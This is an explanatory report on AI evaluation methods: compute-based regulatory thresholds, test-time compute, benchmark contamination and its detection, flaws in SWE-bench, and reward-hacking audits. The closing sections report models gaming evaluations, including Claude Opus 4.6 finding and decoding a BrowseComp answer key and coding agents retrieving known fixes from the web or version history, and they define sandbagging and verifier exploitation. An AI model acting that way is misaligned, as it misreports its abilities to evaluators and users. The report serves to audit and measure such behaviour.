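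The other consequence concerns outside estimates. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates on LessWrong, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the same thread he explained how he would now revise that. He relies partly on what it costs to run the model: assumptions about profit margins and hardware utilization suggest how many parameters are active, and an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters gives the amount of training data. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each. By the standard formula, that comes to

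6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Neither change is extreme, but together they reduce the total by a factor of four, because the parameter count enters the formula twice, directly and through the number of tokens. Both sets of assumptions were plausible to a careful outsider, and only Anthropic's statement gave him a reason to prefer the second. Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

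### Measuring early and checking from outside

Developers can measure training compute much more accurately than outsiders because they have the records, and in the earlier worked example the treatment of discarded rollouts hardly changed the total. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact counting method was not critical, since the compute in the largest runs was growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable if the purpose is to inform readers, because even a figure with a 30% error would be far more accurate than Nesov's first estimate. The method matters more to a company whose legal duties depend on whether its total crosses a threshold.

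Heim and Koessler are also right that a developer can estimate compute before training, when nobody can test the model yet. The estimate shows how much compute the developer plans to use, but little about what the model will be able to do. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Hooker argues more generally that researchers have a poor record of predicting which specific abilities will appear at a given scale.

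Outsiders cannot confirm a single model's training compute from the processor supplier's bill alone. A company that rents out processors knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it can put a ceiling on what a customer computed. But it does not automatically know how the customer divided those hours among training, experiments and serving users. Transformer cites an estimate that serving users takes up 44% of OpenAI's compute.

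Some proposals for international agreements depend on outside checks of this kind, with inspectors monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures undermine such plans, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. The developer of Claude Fable 5.0 has not published the model's total training compute, but Nesov guesses that it was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. In that case, an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP.

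### How many models will cross a fixed line

A threshold that misses some capable models can still catch too many others. In April 2025, Epoch AI's estimates put about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite those counts and forecast how they will grow:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
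|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning first project the total compute that the world will use for AI. They combine two estimates of annual growth, 3.4 times from one source and 6.3 times from the historical record of training, and give the first three times the weight of the second, which produces about 4.1 times. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The number of models crossing each threshold rises every year, so a regulator that hires enough staff for one year will have too few the next.

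The number of models that a law would cover could differ from the forecast, since some models will never enter the EU market and companies that modify existing models could add to the total. The forecast also tends to be too low because it uses Epoch's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Near the top of the range, Kaplan's statement suggests that the forecast is too high, since the database relies on outside estimates for models whose developers keep their compute totals private. If those estimates are a few times too high, some models that appear to be above 10²⁶ are really below it.

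Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker similarly proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, and using an index of several risk measures instead of compute alone. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable and steady, but it rises whether or not the models below it have become safe. A model with a dangerous level of skill at designing pathogens, for example, remains dangerous when a dozen stronger models exist.

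### One model at several budgets

Even an accurate training-compute figure leaves out the compute a model uses after training. *More compute, more capability* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, examines how that compute affects results. Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens on each task. AISI instead raised the token budget step by step on benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare, and recorded how the results changed. A larger budget gives an agent time to notice and fix its mistakes, or to start again.

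On two software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the gain was about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million. Around 8% of AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million. On health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

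The effect is largest for long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 78 of its cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean the agent ran out of tokens.

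AISI summarizes cybersecurity skill as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 80% probability. For models at the current frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The larger budget makes the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens on average. However, they do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

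A training-compute figure cannot reflect the effect of test-time compute, because the model has the same parameters whatever the test-time budget. Test-time compute is also tiny compared with training compute. For the model in the worked example, which has 10¹¹ parameters, generating 50 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one millionth of the training total, not counting the extra computation that long texts require. Adding this to the training total would not visibly change the figure, even though test-time compute can raise the length of tasks a model manages from two hours to fourteen. The person running the model chooses the budget, and larger budgets become affordable as prices fall. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators report a curve of scores against compute, especially where the score is still rising when the test stops.

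### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these limitations. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they do not want it to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. In their scheme, a developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold notifies the regulator and evaluates the model, and the evaluation determines what else is necessary. They think Hooker identifies some real challenges but pays too little attention to the use of compute to trigger these first steps. On their view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing, and the regulator can later lift any precautions that prove unnecessary.

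This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold catches harmless models, at least while the number of models stays manageable. It is less convincing about dangerous models that a threshold misses, because the filter is meant to find them. Heim and Koessler reply that other laws partly cover such models and that regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, as Anthropic's proposal to move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would do. But a tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of algorithmic progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, and each reduction brings in more models from smaller companies.

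Heim and Koessler also argue that the alternatives to compute figures are harder to use. Capability tests track risk more closely, but nobody can run them until there is a model to test, and AISI's results show that the outcome depends on how much the tester spends. Kaplan would still put more weight on capability tests, along with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measurements of that speedup are difficult to publish. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A compute total is much cruder, but a developer can state it in one line of a system card, and a regulator can then decide whether to look further.

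## Benchmark contamination and the checks for it

Capability tests are informative only if the model has not already trained on the questions. This training can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers may accidentally collect test questions from web pages, and *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) describes two other ways. Some tests reuse material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And when evaluators send test questions to a company's model, the company may store them and use them to train later models.

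### Kinds of contamination

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, includes a question about Jack, who has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch. The answer, the average number of pages per book, is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160. The question can enter a model's training data in several forms.

An exact copy repeats the question word for word, with or without the answer. A near copy differs in small ways, such as a replaced word, different punctuation or a missing last sentence. In soft contamination, the training text restates the question in other words. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives such a version of this question, in which Maria has a pile of tomes and the reader must find the mean number of pages in each volume. The numbers and the answer are unchanged, but the two versions never share more than two words in a row. Someone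 may write such a paraphrase to evade checks, but it can also arise innocently, when a model generates practice problems that resemble a benchmark or two people independently write the same exercise.

A developer can also use a test item as a task in reinforcement learning, with only the question and the final answer and no written solution. This happened with Olmo 3, probably by accident. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the model's reinforcement learning data, although its developers had reported results on that benchmark. Such training may raise scores less than fine-tuning on solutions does. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added test items to a short run of reinforcement learning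 and saw no significant gain. One model averaged 39.7% on six benchmarks with the test items and 40.5% without them. A longer run might give a different result.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates leaked test items from "task contamination", in which a model trains on many problems of the same type. GSM8K comes with a training set for this purpose, so it is hard to call that a leak. But a model that has seen 10,000 such problems may solve the next one by following a familiar pattern, and its score then says less about reasoning. (A model that looks up answers during the test is reward hacking, whatever its training data contained.)

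### Matching word sequences

The usual check searches the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) from the benchmark. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, sets out the steps. The developer first normalizes the benchmark text by standardizing the characters, converting everything to lower case and removing very common words. It then lists every 13-gram in the test items, leaving out boilerplate, such as exam instructions, and any sequence that also occurs in the benchmark's own training set. Finally, a program looks up each 13-gram from the training data in this list. The developer can delete the documents that match, count the test items they match, or do both.

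The result depends on the length of the run. Jack's question has 35 words and so 23 runs of 13 words. If someone changes "He knows" to "Jack knows" and "he has" to "he owns", no run of 13 unchanged words remains, and a 13-gram check that counts every word finds nothing. An 8-gram check would still find the copy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, uses 13-grams because longer runs produce fewer accidental matches. Accidental matches can make a check useless. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter for malicious prompts, reports a first attempt with sequences of four characters, which would have removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples.

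A developer also has to decide how much matching text is enough to flag an item. Some flag an item after a single shared run, while others use the share of the item that matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for very large text collections, labels an item "clean" if less than 20% of its 50-character sequences appear in the training data, "dirty" if at least 80% do, and "suspicious" in between. If the same cutoffs applied to 13-grams, a copy of Jack's question with one word changed in the middle would keep 10 of its 23 runs, or 43%, and count as suspicious.

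Very short items need a separate rule because they match by chance or are too short to contain a 13-gram. For formal theorems, *daVinci-Prover* (2026) automatically accepts a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. Long items can match harmlessly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that the matches for three benchmarks came from encyclopedia-style passages quoted in the questions, with no sign that the answers had leaked.

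Published contamination rates can also count different things. The highest rate in *K2-Horizon* is 0.026% of training documents, whereas *daVinci-Prover* reports a share of test items (29 of 2,137, or 1.36%), so the two rates cannot be compared. If a corpus of a billion documents contained every item of a 500-item test, each in a separate document, the rate would be 0.00005% of the documents but 100% of the test. Zhang and colleagues use "train-test overlap" to mean the share of test items, which is the figure that helps a reader interpret a score.

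Even a well-chosen n-gram check misses soft contamination, such as paraphrased or translated test items, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Developers can avoid some of this by checking the data before they transform it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training dataset translated into 36 languages, removed test items from the English originals before translating them.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. A developer can then compare a test item a with a training text b by cosine similarity:

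similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Jack's and Maria's questions should score high even though they share almost no wording.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the settings that the chipmaker Nvidia used to check its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data for contamination. The check cuts test questions and training samples into overlapping pieces of 512 bytes, roughly a short paragraph, and finds the highest similarity between any two pieces. It also measures the share of the question's 8- and 13-word runs that appear in the sample. For each question, it keeps the 20 samples with the best combined score and a few that score highly on one measure. If the similarity is at least 0.75 or the word overlap is at least 0.5, the model Claude Opus 4.6 compares both texts and rates how serious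 the match is. Nvidia deletes samples rated above a set severity.

The 0.75 similarity threshold only determines which pairs go to the judge. No similarity value cleanly separates duplicates from texts that are merely on the same subject, and a value that suits one embedding model may not suit another. When Spiesberger and colleagues took the 0.1% of training texts most similar to items in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, only about 40% were real duplicates. For ZebraLogic, many close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type.

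Some cases count as contamination under one definition but not another. Lan and colleagues wrote a third version of Jack's question, in which Emily has five notebooks in a stack 15 inches high, at 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. An embedding check would probably flag this version. Memorizing it would not give a model the answer to Jack's question, but would give it practice at the calculation that question requires. A developer that reports an overlap rate from embeddings therefore has to say whether it counts such variants as contamination.

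Embedding checks can miss duplicates when the similarity cutoff is too high or the judging model makes a mistake. They also take a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 processors to check about 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Since each check catches different things, it makes sense to report their results separately. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) does this, listing rates for exact matches, 8-grams, embeddings, and embeddings with a model as judge.

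### Reporting overlap: an example

Suppose a test has 500 items, and the developer finds 50 of them in the training data. The model answers 90% of the leaked items correctly and 60% of the others.

| Items | Number | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Clean | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 315 | 63% |

A reader who sees only the headline score of 63% cannot tell this model from one that had trained on 250 of the benchmark's 500 items. If the second model answered 90% of the leaked items correctly, or 225, it would need only 90 correct answers on the other 250 to reach the same score. Its score on the items it had not trained on would be 36%.

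Also reporting the 10% overlap rate helps, but it still leaves a wide range of possible clean scores. With 315 correct answers overall, the clean score could be as low as 59%, if the model got every leaked item right, or as high as 70%, if it got them all wrong. The developer can resolve this by publishing both subset scores, which it can calculate from results it already has. In this case the correction is only three points, but that could still change the order of two models on a leaderboard.

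The 30-point gap between the subsets doesn't measure memorization alone. Leaked items may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, were more likely to have duplicates. Small subsets also give noisy scores, with a standard error of about four points for 50 items. The clean score depends on how well the check finds leaked items. Suppose an embedding search shows that 150 of the 450 "clean" items have paraphrases in the training data, and the model solved 120 of those. Without those items, it solved 150 of 300, so its clean score drops from 60% to 50%. Both scores are accurate for the method used, so the developer has to name the method behind each.

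Overlap rates also vary so much between tests that an average would hide a high rate on one of them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports 27.1% overlap with a Russian set of prompt injections, 3.2% with a benchmark of toxic chat messages and about 0.4% with two others.

A stronger check is to delete the matching data, train again and compare the two models. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* did this with a model of 1.34 billion parameters, removing 0.13% of the source documents. A second training run would be far too expensive for a frontier model, so subset scores are the practical option.

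### How much leaked items raise scores

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data for duplicates of benchmark problems. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning data for one version of the model, then had a Gemini model judge samples of the closest matches. They checked 190 of its verdicts by hand and had a stronger model recheck the apparent duplicates. Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate in meaning among their 100 closest matches, although Olmo's developers had already applied standard decontamination. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, because the search covered so little of the pretraining data.

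The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and one of the duplicates is ordinary code that does this. Programmers write such functions all the time, so a model trained on a lot of code would almost inevitably see them. The CodeForces figure is more troubling because those problems are supposed to require some originality.

To measure the effect on scores, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves:

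| Benchmark and training data | Before | Half with duplicates in training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, regenerated versions | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, reworded versions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |

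On MuSR, which tests multistep reasoning about short stories, the model improved by about 20 points even on items it had never seen in any form. Its score on TrueDetective, a different benchmark of the same type, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning the model learned how to do this particular test. There were exceptions to this pattern. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes made the model worse. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning.

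This is a problem for the subset scores in the previous example. If training on some test items improves performance on the others, the score on the clean subset is inflated too, and the gap between the two scores understates the effect of the leak.

A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The team wrote four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR test items and mixed these 500 items into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. The resulting model outscored one trained on clean data by 16.9 points on those 125 items and by 11.4 points on the other half of the test. Two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave similar results. However, the team took the amount of contamination from its MBPP search, and the same study found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows how contamination at MBPP's level would affect a harder benchmark, but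 few hard benchmarks may be that contaminated.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines contamination during pretraining. The team trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The test is generative, meaning the model writes out a whole solution instead of picking an option. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the ceiling at the highest numbers of copies.

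When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared and accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Longer solutions were harder to reproduce, because one wrong token can make the model depart from its memorized text. Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens, had an even larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems helped models with little contamination but made the others worse at predicting the test solutions, perhaps because they forgot what they had memorized.

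The two studies seem to disagree about whether training on an item helps with a reworded version of it, probably because Schaeffer's models were far too small to do the mathematics and could only repeat what they had memorized. Spiesberger's team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which was trained on step-by-step reasoning and could learn a method from it. The threshold of 100 copies is unlikely to apply to larger models. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training tokens, much more than an accidental leak would, and the advantage from a given number of copies grew with model size.

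### Leaked items and random rewards

Contamination can mislead researchers about training methods as well as models. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. The same procedure did little for Meta's Llama models. If random rewards work, checking whether the model's answers are correct would hardly matter in reinforcement learning.

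In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems from this partial text. The corresponding rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, the Qwen model's completion rate dropped to 0% and its accuracy to 2%. Similarly, it completed 20% of the truncated AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

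To get a test that could not have leaked, the team then wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time, with 300 held back. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which favor wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

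Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the cap on how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability. Random rewards mostly cancel out, but the cap leaves a small bias, which pushes a token's probability back up if it has fallen more than 20% and back down if it has risen more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02 to trigger the downward push, which is impossible, so only the upward push remains. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model is already nearly sure of, including memorized answers. Part of the apparent gain came from the question format. The base model did worse when the questions came in a chat format it had not been trained on, and reinforcement learning mainly brought it back to the level it had without that format.

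The truncated questions are convincing evidence that the model had memorized much of MATH-500. The evidence that memorization explains the gains from random rewards is somewhat weaker, because the arithmetic test also differs from MATH-500 in having no word problems and in basing the reward on how close the answer was, not only on whether it was correct. Still, a developer that reports gains from reinforcement learning on an old public benchmark should show that the gains also appear on a newer one.

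### Detecting contamination without the training data

Wu's team worked from outside, with access only to the model and the test. Other outside methods check whether a model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a test item, or higher probability to the items in their published order than in other orders. A positive result can be strong evidence of contamination, since it is hard to explain how else a model could complete half of a benchmark word for word.

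A negative result from a contamination check is much weaker evidence than a positive one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe of four recent base models on 20 benchmarks and distinguishes models that reproduce only the question from those that also reproduce the answer. It warns that finding no match does not show that the training data were clean. A model may have learned from a benchmark item without being able to recite it, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer could train its model not to reveal the text. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training.

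Contamination is especially hard to detect in reasoning models. In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Wang and colleagues deliberately contaminated several models and tested ten detectors on them. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random leaked item above a random unleaked one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. In one set of experiments, contaminated fine-tuning raised a model's average score on six benchmarks by 8.8 points. Several detectors then reached about 73%, and the best, which requires knowledge of the training data's characteristics, reached 89%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, most detectors moved toward chance and the best fell to 80%, although the model's scores were still about seven points too high.

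The detectors did worse when the contamination came in a final round of fine-tuning on a model that could already reason well. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all the detectors stayed around 50%. The models had also become more confident about unseen questions of the same kind, so the detectors could not distinguish these from the questions used in training. This fits the finding that training on part of a benchmark improves performance on the rest.

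Lan and colleagues report better results with a method they call the Zero-CoT Probe. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Their idea is that reasoning hides memorization, because a capable model can work out the answer whether or not it has seen the question. So they make the model answer immediately and compare its accuracy on the original questions and on versions like Emily's, which have the same structure but new numbers. A model that remembers the answers should do worse on the new versions, while one that is simply good at mental arithmetic should do equally well on both.

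DeepSeek-Math, whose developer confirms that it trained on problems from MATH, answered 37% of those problems correctly without reasoning, 30% when the team paraphrased them, and 20% when it changed the numbers. On GSM1K, a benchmark published after the model's training, it did slightly better with new numbers (18%) than with the originals (16%). Lan and colleagues convert the statistical significance of such a gap into a "contamination confidence":

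B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), confidence = B / (B + 1).

Here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the benchmark were clean. If p is 0.01, B is about 8 and the confidence that the benchmark was contaminated is 0.89. If p is above about 0.37, the confidence is set at 0.5. For DeepSeek-Math, the confidence was about 1.0 on MATH, even with paraphrased questions, and 0.5 on GSM1K. The method also worked on models that the team had fine-tuned on paraphrases and then trained with reinforcement learning. For these models, the confidence was near 1.0 for the contaminated half of a benchmark and 0.50 to 0.64 for the other half.

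A value of 0.89 is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who began by thinking it as likely as not, not the share of the test that leaked. The probe was designed for questions with numerical answers, and it needs a model that will answer without reasoning. Lan and colleagues can force open models to do this by writing the start of the answer themselves. They can only ask closed models to do it, and they expect that to work less well as companies train their models to reason every time. They and Wang's team tested different models, so their results do not show that the probe would have caught the cases the ten detectors missed.

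An outsider can therefore sometimes prove contamination, but cannot certify that a model is clean.

### Fresh, generated and private tests

An evaluator who cannot search the training data can use questions that did not exist when the developer collected them. This shows whether the model can do the task on new items, which is what most readers want to know, though it does not show whether an old benchmark leaked. Results on old and new questions can differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues recall that OpenAI denied any contamination when it reported GPT-4's results on CodeForces, but an outside user then found that the model solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the recent ones.

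The comparison is fair only if the new items are as hard as the old ones. Lan and colleagues asked five students to compare original questions with versions that had new numbers, and they judged 187 of 200 pairs equally difficult. New exams may be harder or easier than old ones, and they are often short. A year's AIME set in Wu's study has 30 problems, so a model with a true success rate of 60% could easily score 50% or 70% by chance.

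Generated tests like Wu's arithmetic problems never run out, but they only work for tasks that a program can both write and solve. New tests can also have soft contamination, because the next competition may contain a problem much like an older one. If training makes a model good at a test's style, as in the MuSR experiment, it will also do well on new items in that style. Whether this matters depends on the use. A company that wants a model for routine code doesn't mind that it has seen many similar functions, but someone who wants to know if a model can solve unfamiliar problems should test it on a different kind of task.

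New tests can also become contaminated. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses questions about company reports that their creator kept off the web until publication, and warns that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated a few months later. Test designers can add new questions regularly, but then this year's scores are hard to compare with last year's. They can also keep the questions private permanently, which requires everyone else to trust one organization's judgment that the test is sound. A simpler precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that designers put in test files so that developers can filter them out. This filtering fails when someone copies the questions without the string.

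### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes from public projects, and many companies train on those projects' code, including the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from only the task's ID. This shows that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI gave no overlap rate, so it is unclear how much this inflated their scores.

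The other reason was that many tasks were faulty. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In some, the hidden tests required a particular function name that was not in the task description. Such flaws increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet the unstated requirement. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included the software release that introduced the required parameter.

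About 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are flawed, so a model without such knowledge is unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. At that level, a difference of a few points between two models may reflect what they remember more than how well they program.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probe found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and if about 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Some tests were too lax and accepted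 incomplete fixes. Others required details that the instructions left out, which a model can supply only by guessing well or by knowing the original code. An overlap rate would help distinguish guessing from knowing the code, but it would not reveal a test that accepts wrong answers.

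## Reward-hacking audits

A model can also pass a test undeservedly by finding the answer somewhere or tampering with the check. The score looks the same as when a test is too lax, so evaluators have to examine how the model worked to tell these cases apart. In a reward-hacking audit, evaluators systematically search a model's attempts, in training or testing, for reward hacking and report the result as a rate.

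### What counts as reward hacking

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under the evaluation function. This excludes blunders that lower the score, as well as ordinary correct solutions, which are intended.

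Reward hacking, unlike contamination, happens during an attempt, for instance when a model downloads a known bug fix. In *Coding or Cheating?*, an audit of nine coding models, Gui (2026) makes the same distinction and treats recall from training as honest work.

Honest errors are harder to distinguish from reward hacking, because wrong code sometimes passes weak tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, distinguishes them by how the model got the code to pass. The paper counts a pass as reward hacking if the model took steps that no legitimate debugging would include, even when the final code works. If the model debugged normally and the tests missed a fault, the paper treats the pass as a flaw in the tests.

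Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for instance to appear less dangerous. It lowers the score, so auditors who read only the successful attempts will never find it.

*One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software agents, distinguishes two forms of reward hacking. In verifier exploitation, the model changes or bypasses the tests so that a wrong solution passes. In solution leakage, it recovers the real fix from the project's later history or from another website. Leaked fixes generally work, although they don't show that the model could have written them, while code that passes by verifier exploitation may not work at all.

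### Two borderline cases

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, so evaluators have to let the model search. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then looked for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

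The two successes meet both conditions of the definition, since the benchmark's designers wanted the model to find the facts, not the key. The sixteen failures earned no reward, so on a strict reading they were not reward hacking. An auditor correcting a score can ignore them, but one studying how the model tends to behave should count all eighteen attempts.

Anthropic also corrected the scores in the model's system card after improving its detection software. For a single agent, it marked three more flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the software flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those questions without the leaks, and 8 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If it had marked all 11 wrong, the team's score would have been about 85.9%.

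The other case involves much larger numbers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models. A reviewing model read the task and full record for each of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without seeing whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's version history, which was still in the test environment.

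Whether this is cheating depends on what the test is for. Programmers often look up existing fixes, and the environment allowed it. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the web open, but argues that on old public bugs, web access mixes coding ability with the ability to find answers. That is a good reason to call it reward hacking here, because people use SWE-bench Pro scores to judge how well a model fixes bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

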